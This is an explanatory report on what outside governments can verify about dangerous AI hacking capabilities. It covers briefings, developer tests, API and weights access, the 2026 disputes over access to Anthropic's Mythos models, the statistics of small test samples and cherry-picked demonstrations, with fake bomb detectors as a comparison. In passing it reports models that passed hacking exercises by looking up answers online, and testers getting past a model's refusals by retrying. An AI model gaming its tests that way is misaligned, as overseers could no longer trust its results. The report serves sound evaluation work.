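# What an outside government can verify about dangerous AI capabilities: briefings, developer tests, API access and weights

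## The four kinds of evidence and who gets them

Governments now have to judge claims about artificial intelligence (AI) models that they did not build. A company may announce that its model can break into computer networks without human help, or assure a ministry that the model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. Both are dangerous-capability claims, meaning statements that a model can, or cannot, do something that could cause serious harm. An outside government is one that did not build the model and usually has no legal authority over the company that did. It may have a briefing or a demonstration, or the developer's own test results. Sometimes its staff can question the running model, and in rare cases they can work on the model itself.

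In the spring of 2026, officials in London and Brussels had to judge the same model with very different evidence. On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit software flaws on its own, and released it only to selected organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models by agreement with their developers, could test the model directly. It ran Mythos Preview through hacking exercises it had built itself and published the model's failures as well as its successes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

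EU institutions were still asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos in May. According to Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency*, no EU government or company seemed to have hands-on use of the model. OpenAI had just offered European partners a cybersecurity model of its own, and a European Commission spokesperson said the talks with Anthropic were "not yet at the same stage". Officials in Brussels had AISI's published summary and whatever Anthropic chose to tell them, but they could not test the model themselves.

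### The model and what surrounds it

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from hand-written rules. Training produces a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run, inspect and retrain the model, so developers of the most capable models mostly guard them closely.

A system is the model together with everything that the developer or a customer puts around it: standing instructions, software tools such as a web browser or a command line, filters that screen what goes in and what comes out. Some of these parts are safeguards, whose job is to stop users from reaching a capability that the model has. Refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down certain requests, is a safeguard. So are filters and account checks. A model that refuses to write an attack program may be perfectly able to write one,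 and an official who tests only the finished product can easily mistake the refusal for an inability. For this reason developers frequently supply the US government's testers with versions that have reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is its AI testing centre, inside the Commerce Department.)

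Most outsiders reach a model through an API (application programming interface). The outsider's computer sends an input to the developer's computers, which run the model and send back the output, so the outsider doesn't receive the weights.

Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during and after training. Checkpoints that share a model's name can differ in ability. After the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its tests of Mythos Preview, it received access to a newer checkpoint of the same model. A finding about "Mythos Preview" therefore applies only to the checkpoint tested, on the dates it was tested.

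### Who picks the task, who runs it, who sees the failures

The four kinds of evidence differ in how much of the work the government does itself. Failures deserve particular attention because a model that succeeds once in ten attempts can produce the same impressive recording as one that succeeds nine times in ten.

In a demonstration, the developer chooses the task, sets the conditions and shows the model at work. Its staff normally run the session. They know how many rehearsals failed, but visitors learn only of failures that happen in front of them. A briefing offers less evidence, since officials hear a description and may never see the model do anything. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that Commission officials preparing to visit San Francisco on 28 May planned to learn more about what Mythos could do and to request access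 to it. Such a visit can yield a briefing or a demonstration, but testing requires a further agreement.

A developer-run evaluation is a test that the company designs, runs and reports. Unlike a demonstration, it has a method that others can read, including the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each and the scoring rule. The company usually publishes the results in a system card, a document describing a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The company's staff see every failure, but the company chooses which ones to report to the government and in how much detail. The government can always ask for more.

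With API access, the government rather than the developer chooses the tasks. Its staff write the inputs, decide how many attempts to allow and keep all the outputs, so they see every failure in their tests. AISI had this control in its work on Mythos Preview, where it built the exercises, set a computing budget for the attempts and recorded where the model got stuck. But the developer still operates the model. It chooses which checkpoint to run and which safeguards to apply, and unless it agrees otherwise, it can log the whole test, including questions that a security service would rather not share with a foreign company.

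Weights access lets the government run, inspect and modify the model, on its own computers or on the developer's premises. Government staff choose and run the tasks, and on their own computers they may be the only people who see the failures. They can also do things that APIs don't normally permit, such as retraining the model to remove its refusals or examining its internal computations. Working on the developer's premises gives up some of these advantages, because the company owns the machines and may have staff in the building. If a developer publishes its weights for anyone to download, every government with enough computing power already has this kind of access. For closed models, a government has to negotiate access or have the legal power to require it.

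### Access in 2026

The European negotiations over Mythos took most of the year. By mid-April Anthropic was discussing its models with the European Commission, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (2026). In May it declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The invitation had come at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. At the end of that month Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, its programme that lets selected organisations test Mythos before wider release. ENISA would be the first EU agency with access to the model, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June.

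Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, but the two still had to agree on how the European side would keep it secure, according to a source quoted in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. A US export directive then created uncertainty around a meeting planned for 18 June, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*.

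On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) noted that Anthropic had released the model to a limited number of approved partners in June, so ENISA started about three months after them. Anthropic had already released its successor, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, and Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported that ENISA did not yet have access to it.

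Regnier's statement did not specify which kind of access ENISA had. According to Nieuws.nl, ENISA was testing the model's ability to detect vulnerabilities. An agency that uses a model to look for vulnerabilities in European software will learn a good deal about the model, but not necessarily what it could do for an attacker, which requires tests designed for that question.

Britain started the year with more access but for a few weeks had less. AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, and that similar US organisations did have access. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described a fear in Britain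 that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, so the gap might be a single decision and not a policy.

The milder reading lasted only until 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the administration wanted to make US systems secure before partners received the models, and could ask this "because they're American companies" (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic appeared to have complied already. Its announcement of Mythos 5.1 said the model was available only to a set of US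 organisations, and promised to work with the US government on widening access to domestic and foreign partners.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request (Reuters, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI would keep testing models before release and said he was "very confident" of access to the latest ones. Pressed on whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). The interruption had lasted 17 days. Anthropic made its decision on Mythos 5.1 before the interruption, and neither The Straits Times nor Stan reported that AISI had since received that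 model.

### What each government can demand

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that only new legislation would give it one. Developers do have a reason to cooperate, because AISI has money, skilled staff and a record of useful findings. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex took the Mythos 5.1 episode as proof that an institute in this position "has no teeth", and he argued for mandatory independent testing. A British law would partly address his complaint, because it could bind companies that sell in Britain. It would have less power over a model that a company offers only to American customers, and none over the White House.

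The United States is a special case because the leading Western developers are mostly American and Congress could regulate them. So far it has not required them to submit models for testing, so CAISI relies on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models since 2024, and on 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the public had never seen. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, but the companies can withdraw at any time and CAISI cannot block a release (The Next Web, *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*). Meta had still not signed in late June, when the White House was pressing it to do so, according to Hale (2026) in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

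President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a second arrangement alongside these agreements. It gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners with the government. The order expressly states that these provisions do not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

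The order has two drawbacks for an outside government. The benchmarking process is classified, and the order provides for sharing assessments with AI developers and researchers but does not mention allied governments. Washington also helps choose the trusted partners, which gives it a say in who else sees a model early. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials completed the framework on time, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published it in September. The older agreements were not much more open. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* observed that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests. An ally told that the United States has tested a model may therefore be unable to find out what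 the test was.

In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department centre, which now appears to be called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article raised concerns about the centre's independence but gave no evidence that anyone had altered a test result. An ally that relies on the centre's findings would still want to know who can influence them before they are shared.

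The EU is the only one of the three with a legal power to compel access. Its AI Act gives this power to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and enforcement began in August 2026. Under Article 91, the Office can request information from a company. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, the Office may run its own evaluation of the model under Article 92. It may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, which the Act defines as a risk specific to the most capable models that could do serious harm across the Union. Before requesting access, the Office can open a "structured dialogue" about the company's internal tests and safeguards. The formal request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, as well as the fines for refusing, which can reach 3% of global revenue or 15 million euros. Under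 Article 93, the Commission can request measures from a company and make the company's own commitments binding.

Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets the Commission order access through an API, internal access, and access to source code, the weights and the infrastructure hosting the model. It can also order that evaluators be able to inspect and modify the system's state while it is running. The order can extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The company must make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. Where the integrity or confidentiality of the work requires it, the Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This addresses the worry that a developer could watch a test through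 its own API.

The regulation also requires the outside experts who do the testing to be independent of the developer. The Commission must review their contracts with that developer, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, if the Commission finds at first sight that a company has infringed the Act, it may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market.

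On paper, the EU can obtain a company's own test results, API access and weights access, not just a demonstration, but how far these powers reach is open to dispute. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and the Act defines a provider partly as one that places a model on the market or puts a system into service. A company could argue that Article 92 doesn't cover a model still in its laboratory, or one it offers only to American organisations. Mythos 5.1 would have been a natural test of that argument in September 2026.

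The Commission has taken a broader view. In April Regnier noted that Anthropic had committed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and that the code requires developers to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". That duty produces an evaluation run by the developer and does not imply that the Commission may test an unreleased model. In May he said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began, the Commission would ensure that it received access to Mythos "if needed", but he did not show where the Act grants that power for a model that is not on the European market.

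ENISA's access did not settle the matter. It came about five weeks after the powers began, which may have helped, but Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and mentioned no order under Article 92. ENISA is also a cybersecurity agency and does not enforce the Act. Even a sound legal order would be hard to carry out, because the weights and the engineers are in the United States. The Commission can fine a company that refuses but cannot enter a data centre in another country, and a company under instructions from Washington might accept the fine rather than comply.

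Most other governments have neither AISI's working relationships nor the EU's statute. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help, but without access to the model these bodies can do little to check a claim like the one Anthropic made in April. That month, Germany's central bank warned that European governments needed to request access to Mythos to protect their financial institutions. Several American banks were already arranging access. If a model is on general sale, a government without special access can open an ordinary customer account and test the model with all its safeguards in place. If the developer has held the model back, the government has to rely on the system card, if there is one, the published findings of AISI or CAISI, and whatever briefing the company agrees to give.

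## Stating the claim so that evidence can bear on it

The claim that a model is "dangerous at hacking" is too vague to check with any kind of access, because it doesn't specify which attack the model can carry out, against what target, how often and at what cost. People can also disagree about the same result because they have different claims in mind. In 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Nicholas Carlini, had a team of Claude models write a C compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. Enthusiasts saw months of expert engineering done in days, while critics thought the compiler fell short of what a competent compiler engineer would have delivered. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, attribute such confusion to uncertainty about what the experiment was measuring. They recommend that testers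 state which capability they are measuring and which claims would follow from a success.

The best time to state a claim precisely is before anyone has seen a result. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a testing network whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the EU, advises evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring, because the definition limits the claims they can make afterwards. An outside government often learns of a claim only after the company has run its tests, but it can still write the claim out in full before opening the results and ask the company whether that is what it meant.

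A company that calls its model dangerous at hacking, or assures a ministry that it is harmless, could mean any of the seven things below. The examples use an invented model and test network. The amount of work allowed per attempt is often measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

| Type of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Success claim | On 3 March this checkpoint took over the test network without human help. |
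| Rate claim | With 100 million tokens per attempt, it takes over the test network in at least 30% of attempts. |
| Comparison claim | With the same tasks and budget, it gets further into the network than the company's previous model. |
| Absence claim | It cannot take over the test network, even when skilled people try to make it. |
| Safeguard claim | Customers using the finished product cannot get it to attack a network. |
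| Real-world claim | A criminal group could use it to take over a hospital's network. |
| Disclosure claim | The company has no other model, and no other test results, that bear on the question. |

### Successes, rates and comparisons

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can complete a task, even if its other attempts fail. In April the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model finished in 3 of its 10 attempts.

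The success does have to be real. CAISI searched the records of its past tests and found models that had passed hacking exercises by looking up the answers online. An official should therefore ask to see the record of the run and ask whether anyone helped. Kapoor and colleagues asked an AI agent (a model that works through a long task with software tools) to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The published app proved that the agent had succeeded, but the testers also recorded five human interventions. Four were due to Apple's rules or a technical fault, and the fifth came when the agent lost track of login details it already had. The testers ran the full task only once, so they could not say how often the agent would succeed.

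A claim about a success rate needs a percentage, a token budget and a description of the tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* includes all three in its estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the institute's collection. The budget matters because the institute allows 40 times as many tokens in its network simulations, and its testers expect results to keep improving with even more.

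How successes are counted also matters. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten tries about 97% of the time, and a company could truthfully report either number. If an attacker can retry unnoticed, the higher number better reflects the risk.

To test a claim that compares two models, evaluators need to give both the same tasks and the same budget. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, each model had five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On the longer network simulations, GLM-5.2 only matched the older Opus 4.5. AISI treated the simulation result as weaker evidence because there were far fewer simulations than tasks.

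Comparisons also go wrong when two checkpoints share a name. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Some people had argued that the two models were about equal. One likely source of the confusion was that Mythos Preview had two versions, an early internal checkpoint and a much stronger one from April. A model can be better at hacking than its predecessor and still be bad at it, so even a careful comparison doesn't establish how dangerous the model is.

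### Safeguards, real targets and undisclosed models

A safeguard claim is about the finished product and the people who try to get around its protections. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable model, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals by retrying the same tasks a few times. One refusal is therefore weak evidence for a safeguard claim.

A claim about what a model can do in the real world needs an argument that connects the test to real conditions. The AI Security Institute concluded from The Last Ones, a test on a simulated network, that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the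 model could attack a well-defended system. A test can also understate what a model can do. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent may fail because a website requires it to prove that it is human, or because a service limits its requests. A determined attacker would handle such obstacles by hand.

A disclosure claim is about the company, so testing the model you have been given does little to check it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that public information rarely lets outsiders tell whether a company has softened or withheld bad findings. They also want auditors to examine models that a company uses only internally, since these can cause harm without reaching a customer. Of the four levels of assurance they propose, only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and they judge that the top two are not yet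 feasible.

### Why failures cannot settle an absence claim

A success claim is true if the model did the thing under some set of conditions, so one checked case proves it. An absence claim covers every set of conditions, including every prompt, tool and budget, and any further training someone might give the model. Testers can try only some of them. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. By October 2026, *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) had called the point a commonplace.

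Barnett and Thiergart give an example in which a model's score rose sharply although the model itself did not change. In one test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in only 5% of cases. Another team then gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, and it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. The 5% score was therefore far below the limit of what the model could do.

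The AI Security Institute (AISI) was careful about this when it reported that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. The model had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its skill against industrial equipment was largely untested. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had completed the exercise in 3 of 10 attempts. This doesn't prove that the earlier checkpoint could have done so, but a ministry that had recorded "Mythos Preview cannot do this" in April would have had a false statement on file within weeks.

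Officials can often replace a claim that a capability is absent with a narrower one that evidence can test. Records can confirm, for example, that two specialists spent three weeks trying to make a particular checkpoint take over the test network, and that all 200 attempts failed. Where the worry is misuse by people, officials may be able to conclude more, because they only need to know whether attackers could bring out the capability. If testers are better at this than the attackers, perhaps because they have a version of the model without safety training, their failure is a reason to expect the attackers to fail too. Barnett and Thiergart think this inference is possible in principle but doubt that current tests are good enough to support it, and they especially doubt that testers can outdo a hostile state. Testers also lose most of their advantage if someone steals or publishes the weights.

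### The likelihood ratio

Failures are still evidence, and the likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. The ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the ratio is above 1, the evidence supports the claim, and if it is below 1, the evidence counts against it. If the ratio is 1, the evidence has no bearing on the claim.

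Suppose a company claims that its model cannot take over a certain test network, and a government team makes ten attempts, all of which fail. If the claim is true, ten failures were certain, so the top number of the likelihood ratio is 1. The bottom number depends on what the official takes "false" to mean. If it means that the model has a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the probability that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.35, or about 2.9. An official who initially gave the claim a 50% chance of being true should now give it about 74%.

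How much ten failures tell the official depends heavily on the success rate being tested. Ten failures are 1,024 times as likely from a model that can't do the task as from one that succeeds half the time, which all but rules out a 50% success rate. They are only 1.1 times as likely as from a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, so the official has learned almost nothing about whether the model has a 1% success rate. Even that rate can matter a great deal in hacking, where attempts are cheap. AISI put the cost of one full run at its network simulation with Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85, so an attacker with a 1% success rate could expect about one success for $8,500.

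A single genuine success among the ten would have made the top number zero and refuted the claim. But the test provides no evidence if the team used poor prompts or a broken tool, because the model would then have failed whether or not it had the ability. Both probabilities would be 1, so the ratio would be 1, and another thousand runs of the same kind would not change it. Claims that a model lacks an ability therefore depend on elicitation, the work of getting the model's best performance.

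*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit of an AI system as a hypothesis test and judges it by two rates. The true positive rate is how often the audit raises an alarm when something is wrong, and the false positive rate is how often it does so when nothing is. Dividing the first by the second gives the same likelihood ratio, here for an alarm. If a test flags 80% of the models that have a dangerous capability and 5% of those that lack it, an alarm is 16 times as probable when the capability is present. A clean result is less informative, since it is just under five times as probable when the capability is absent (95% divided by 20%).

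Cen and Alur also show that the auditor's starting presumption decides who has to produce evidence. A company does best by handing over as little as possible if the auditor presumes there is no problem, but it has a reason to be forthcoming if the auditor presumes there is one. A statistical test can reject a presumption but cannot confirm it, so a government that presumes a model lacks a dangerous capability, and finds no evidence against this, has not proved that the model lacks it. Even a government with no legal power over the company can choose which presumption to use in its own findings.

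### What ten attempts can show

Rate claims raise a different problem, because testers can often run an expensive task only a few times. An official wants to know the true rate, meaning the share of attempts that would succeed over a very long series under the same conditions. The success rate in a few runs can differ widely from the true rate by chance.

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the usual upper bound on its true success rate, called a one-sided 95% bound, is the highest rate at which ten straight failures would still happen 5% of the time. If p is that rate, then (1 − p)<sup>10</sup> = 0.05, which gives a p of about 26%. So a model that succeeds in one attempt out of four could still fail all ten. After 300 failures and no successes, the same calculation gives a bound of about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick approximation, though it is a little high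 for short series.

Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones. If its true success rate were below about 7%, three or more successes in 10 attempts would happen less than 2.5% of the time. If the rate were above about 65%, three or fewer would be equally rare. The result is therefore compatible with any rate from roughly 7% to 65%, and "it works about a third of the time" is far too precise. Thirty successes in 100 attempts would narrow the range to between 21% and 40%.

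Companies and researchers often calculate error bars with a shortcut that works only for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows how it fails on small ones. If a model fails all ten attempts, the shortcut gives an error bar of zero width, although ten failures don't prove that the success rate is zero. In the paper's simulations, ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The 7% to 65% range comes from an exact method that Bowyer and colleagues consider too cautious. They prefer the Wilson interval, which would give 11% to 60%, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends it for yes-or-no results. The choice makes little difference to an official because both ranges are very wide.

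Having few attempts is an even bigger problem for comparisons. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and the older one in 3 of 10. But if those nine successes and eleven failures were divided at random between the two checkpoints, ten results each, the newer one would lead by at least this much about 18% of the time. Its success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved.

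All of this arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent, but often they are not. The 350 runs from five attempts at each of 70 tasks carry less information than one attempt at each of 350 tasks, because a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the standard correction for this kind of clustering gave unreliable ranges when samples were small. AISI warns that its estimates for the longest hacking tasks are based on only six tasks.

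The test runs must also match the use that matters. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* lists unstated assumptions among the common faults in reported test results, and the assumption that the runs match the use is easy to leave unstated. If a model fails at one break-in 300 times with the same prompt and tools, the upper limit on its success rate is about 1% for that break-in with that prompt and those tools. The limit does not apply to a criminal group that writes a better prompt.

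## Judging a briefing or a demonstration

Shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, OpenAI held an event in Washington to show about 50 cyber defence staff from across the federal government what its new cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, could do. That week it also began briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The company wanted to get these allies vetted and signed up to use the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*. An official at such a briefing may have to judge a model that nobody in their government has used.

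A genuine success shows that the model can do the task. But officials usually also want to know how often it succeeds, what else it can do and how much help it needs, and for that they rely on what the company tells them.

### What the audience doesn't see

If a model completes a certain attack in only 2% of its attempts, a company that makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and it can show visitors a recording of that one. With 35 attempts, the chance is still slightly above 50%. AISI paid about $85 for a full run at its network simulation. At that price, 100 attempts would cost about $8,500, which is very little for a company that wants a government's attention.

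A successful demonstration is much weaker evidence when the company can choose which attempt to show. Suppose an official wants to know whether a model succeeds at a task 2% or 50% of the time. If the official watches a single unrehearsed attempt, a success is 25 times as probable from the stronger model. If the company can make 100 attempts and show the best, a success is almost certain from the stronger model and 87% probable from the weaker one, so this likelihood ratio falls to about 1.15. The official then learns almost nothing from the recording about which model produced it.

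A live session mostly prevents the company from showing only successful attempts, because it can't know in advance which attempts will work. But the company can still choose the tasks. Suppose it has tested the model on 100 different break-ins, and the model always succeeds at five and always fails at the rest. Staff can demonstrate any of the five live, as often as the visitors like. If the visitors instead picked a task at random from the 100, the model would fail 95% of the time.

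Human help is harder to notice. If an attack has ten steps and the model has a 70% chance of getting each one right, it completes the whole attack 2.8% of the time without help (0.7¹⁰). If an engineer at the keyboard spots each failed step and tells the model to try it once more, its chance of passing each step rises to 91% and its chance of completing the attack to 39%. The engineer has done none of the hacking and could honestly tell the visitors so. An engineer who knows where the flaw is may also write a prompt that steers the model towards it, perhaps without meaning to.

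At a briefing or a demonstration, officials can ask how many attempts the company made, how many tasks it tried, what its staff did during the successful run, which checkpoint they used and what the run cost. They will have only the company's word for the answers. But a specific written answer can later be shown to be false, and a company has more to lose from a false statement to a ministry than from a vague impression it left in a meeting.

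### Which way the developer gains

A company may overstate its model's capabilities to attract customers and investors. The government staff at OpenAI's event were also potential customers, and Axios reported that government applicants go through the same vetting as commercial ones. A company may also understate those capabilities to avoid regulation or a delayed release. In the United States, for example, the government may now request early access to a model that scores high on hacking.

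For each statement, the official should ask how likely the company would be to make it if it were false. Suppose a company would advertise strong hacking skills 95% of the time if its model had them and 40% of the time if it didn't, because the advertisement brings in business either way. The likelihood ratio is then about 2.4. If admitting to the same skills would delay a profitable release, the company might do so 50% of the time when the admission was true and 2% of the time when it was false, a ratio of 25. These numbers are invented, but they show why a statement against a company's interest is stronger evidence.

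A company's interest isn't always clear. Anthropic gave up sales by offering Mythos Preview to only around 40 organisations, so its warning about the model looks like a statement against interest. But calling a model too dangerous to sell is also excellent publicity, and restricting access makes it more valuable to the organisations that get it. AISI's tests later confirmed that the model was very good at hacking, but an official could not have worked that out from Anthropic's motives.

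A demonstration that a model cannot do something is much weaker evidence than a demonstration that it can, because a company can easily make its model fail or refuse.

### The fake bomb detectors

Governments have bought worthless equipment that seemed to work when its sellers demonstrated it. James McCormick, a British businessman, sold more than 7,000 bomb detectors, including the ADE 651, to Iraq and other buyers. He charged between $2,500 and $30,000 for each detector, which cost him less than $50. He had modelled them on a golf ball finder, and they consisted of a plastic handle with a swinging aerial. Hone (2013), the judge who sentenced him to ten years in prison, said in *R -v- James McCormick* that they detected explosives "no better than random chance".

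The journalist Adam Higginbotham said in Milwaukee Public Media's *In Iraq, One Scammer Took Advantage Of The IED Epidemic* (2013) that Baghdad had the devices at more than 1,400 checkpoints, where they were almost the only bomb-detection equipment. Hone accepted that Iraqi checkpoints also used other detectors, and nobody could prove that the ADE had caused a particular death. He still concluded that the fraud had in all probability contributed to deaths and injuries.

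Another British businessman, Gary Bolton, sold a similar device called the GT200, which X-rays showed to be an empty box. Official support helped him sell it. British army engineers demonstrated it at arms fairs, and one official in their export team called it "the best thing since sliced bread", according to KentOnline. Bolton's offices also held two letters of recommendation from that team. The engineers had tested only an earlier detector, the Mole, which they found unreliable and accurate about 30% of the time. BBC's *Gary Bolton guilty of selling fake bomb detectors* reported that they had never tested the GT200. An official who receives another government's endorsement of an AI model should likewise check whether that government tested the model and, if so, which version.

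The best evidence of how a demonstration can mislead comes from a 1998 test of a related device, the DKL LifeGuard, which its maker sold as a way to detect people through any material. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, had a senior manager from the company use the device to find a person hiding in one of five large crates. In the opening trials everyone could see which crate the person entered, and the manager picked the right one 10 times out of 10. The testers then made the trials double-blind, so neither the operator nor the investigators knew the answer, and the manager picked the right crate 6 times out of 25. Guessing would give five correct picks on average, and six or more about 38% of the time.

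The opening trials were in effect a demonstration. Guessing would produce ten out of ten about once in ten million series, so a visitor who didn't consider what the operator already knew might have found the evidence overwhelming. The Mole failed in the same way. According to Longreads' *How a British businessman named James McCormick made millions selling fake bomb-detectors*, it scored perfectly while the operator could see the explosive and did no better than chance once he couldn't.

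| Test | Correct when the operator knew the answer | Correct in blind trials | Chance rate | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKL LifeGuard, United States, 1998 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 25 | 1 in 5 | 5 |
| GT200, Thailand, 2010 | none reported | 4 of 20 | 1 in 4 | 5 |
| GT200, Mexico, 2011 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 20 | 1 in 8 | 2.5 |

Thailand owned 535 GT200 bomb detectors, which had cost at least $27,000 each. On 14 February 2010 its science ministry tested the device in 20 trials, each with explosives placed in one of four boxes. The operators found the right box four times. A device that could find the right box half the time would score four or fewer in only about 0.6% of such tests. Confidentiality agreements prevented the testers from opening the device, but the test didn't require that. Two days after the test, Prime Minister Abhisit Vejjajiva said Thailand would buy no more of them,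 according to Reuters' *Government halts purchase of British-made bomb detector* (2010). The head of the army had earlier arranged a demonstration to convince journalists that the detector worked. Even after the test, he said he would not order his soldiers to stop using it.

A Cambridge physicist, Michael Sutherland, later tested the GT200 with TNT, and it succeeded in 2 of 24 blind trials. The BBC reported that this was worse than chance. Bolton was invited but did not attend.

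McCormick told the court that he "never had any negative results from customers", according to BBC's *Fake bomb detector seller James McCormick jailed*. Even if that was true, it would prove little. Almost no car that reaches a checkpoint contains a bomb, so a guard who waves cars through will nearly always be right, whatever the detector does. The jury at Bolton's trial heard that he did receive a negative result, from a 2001 test in which the detection rate was 9%, according to BBC's *Businessman Gary Bolton 'sold fake bomb detectors'*. His later customers had no way of knowing this unless he told them.

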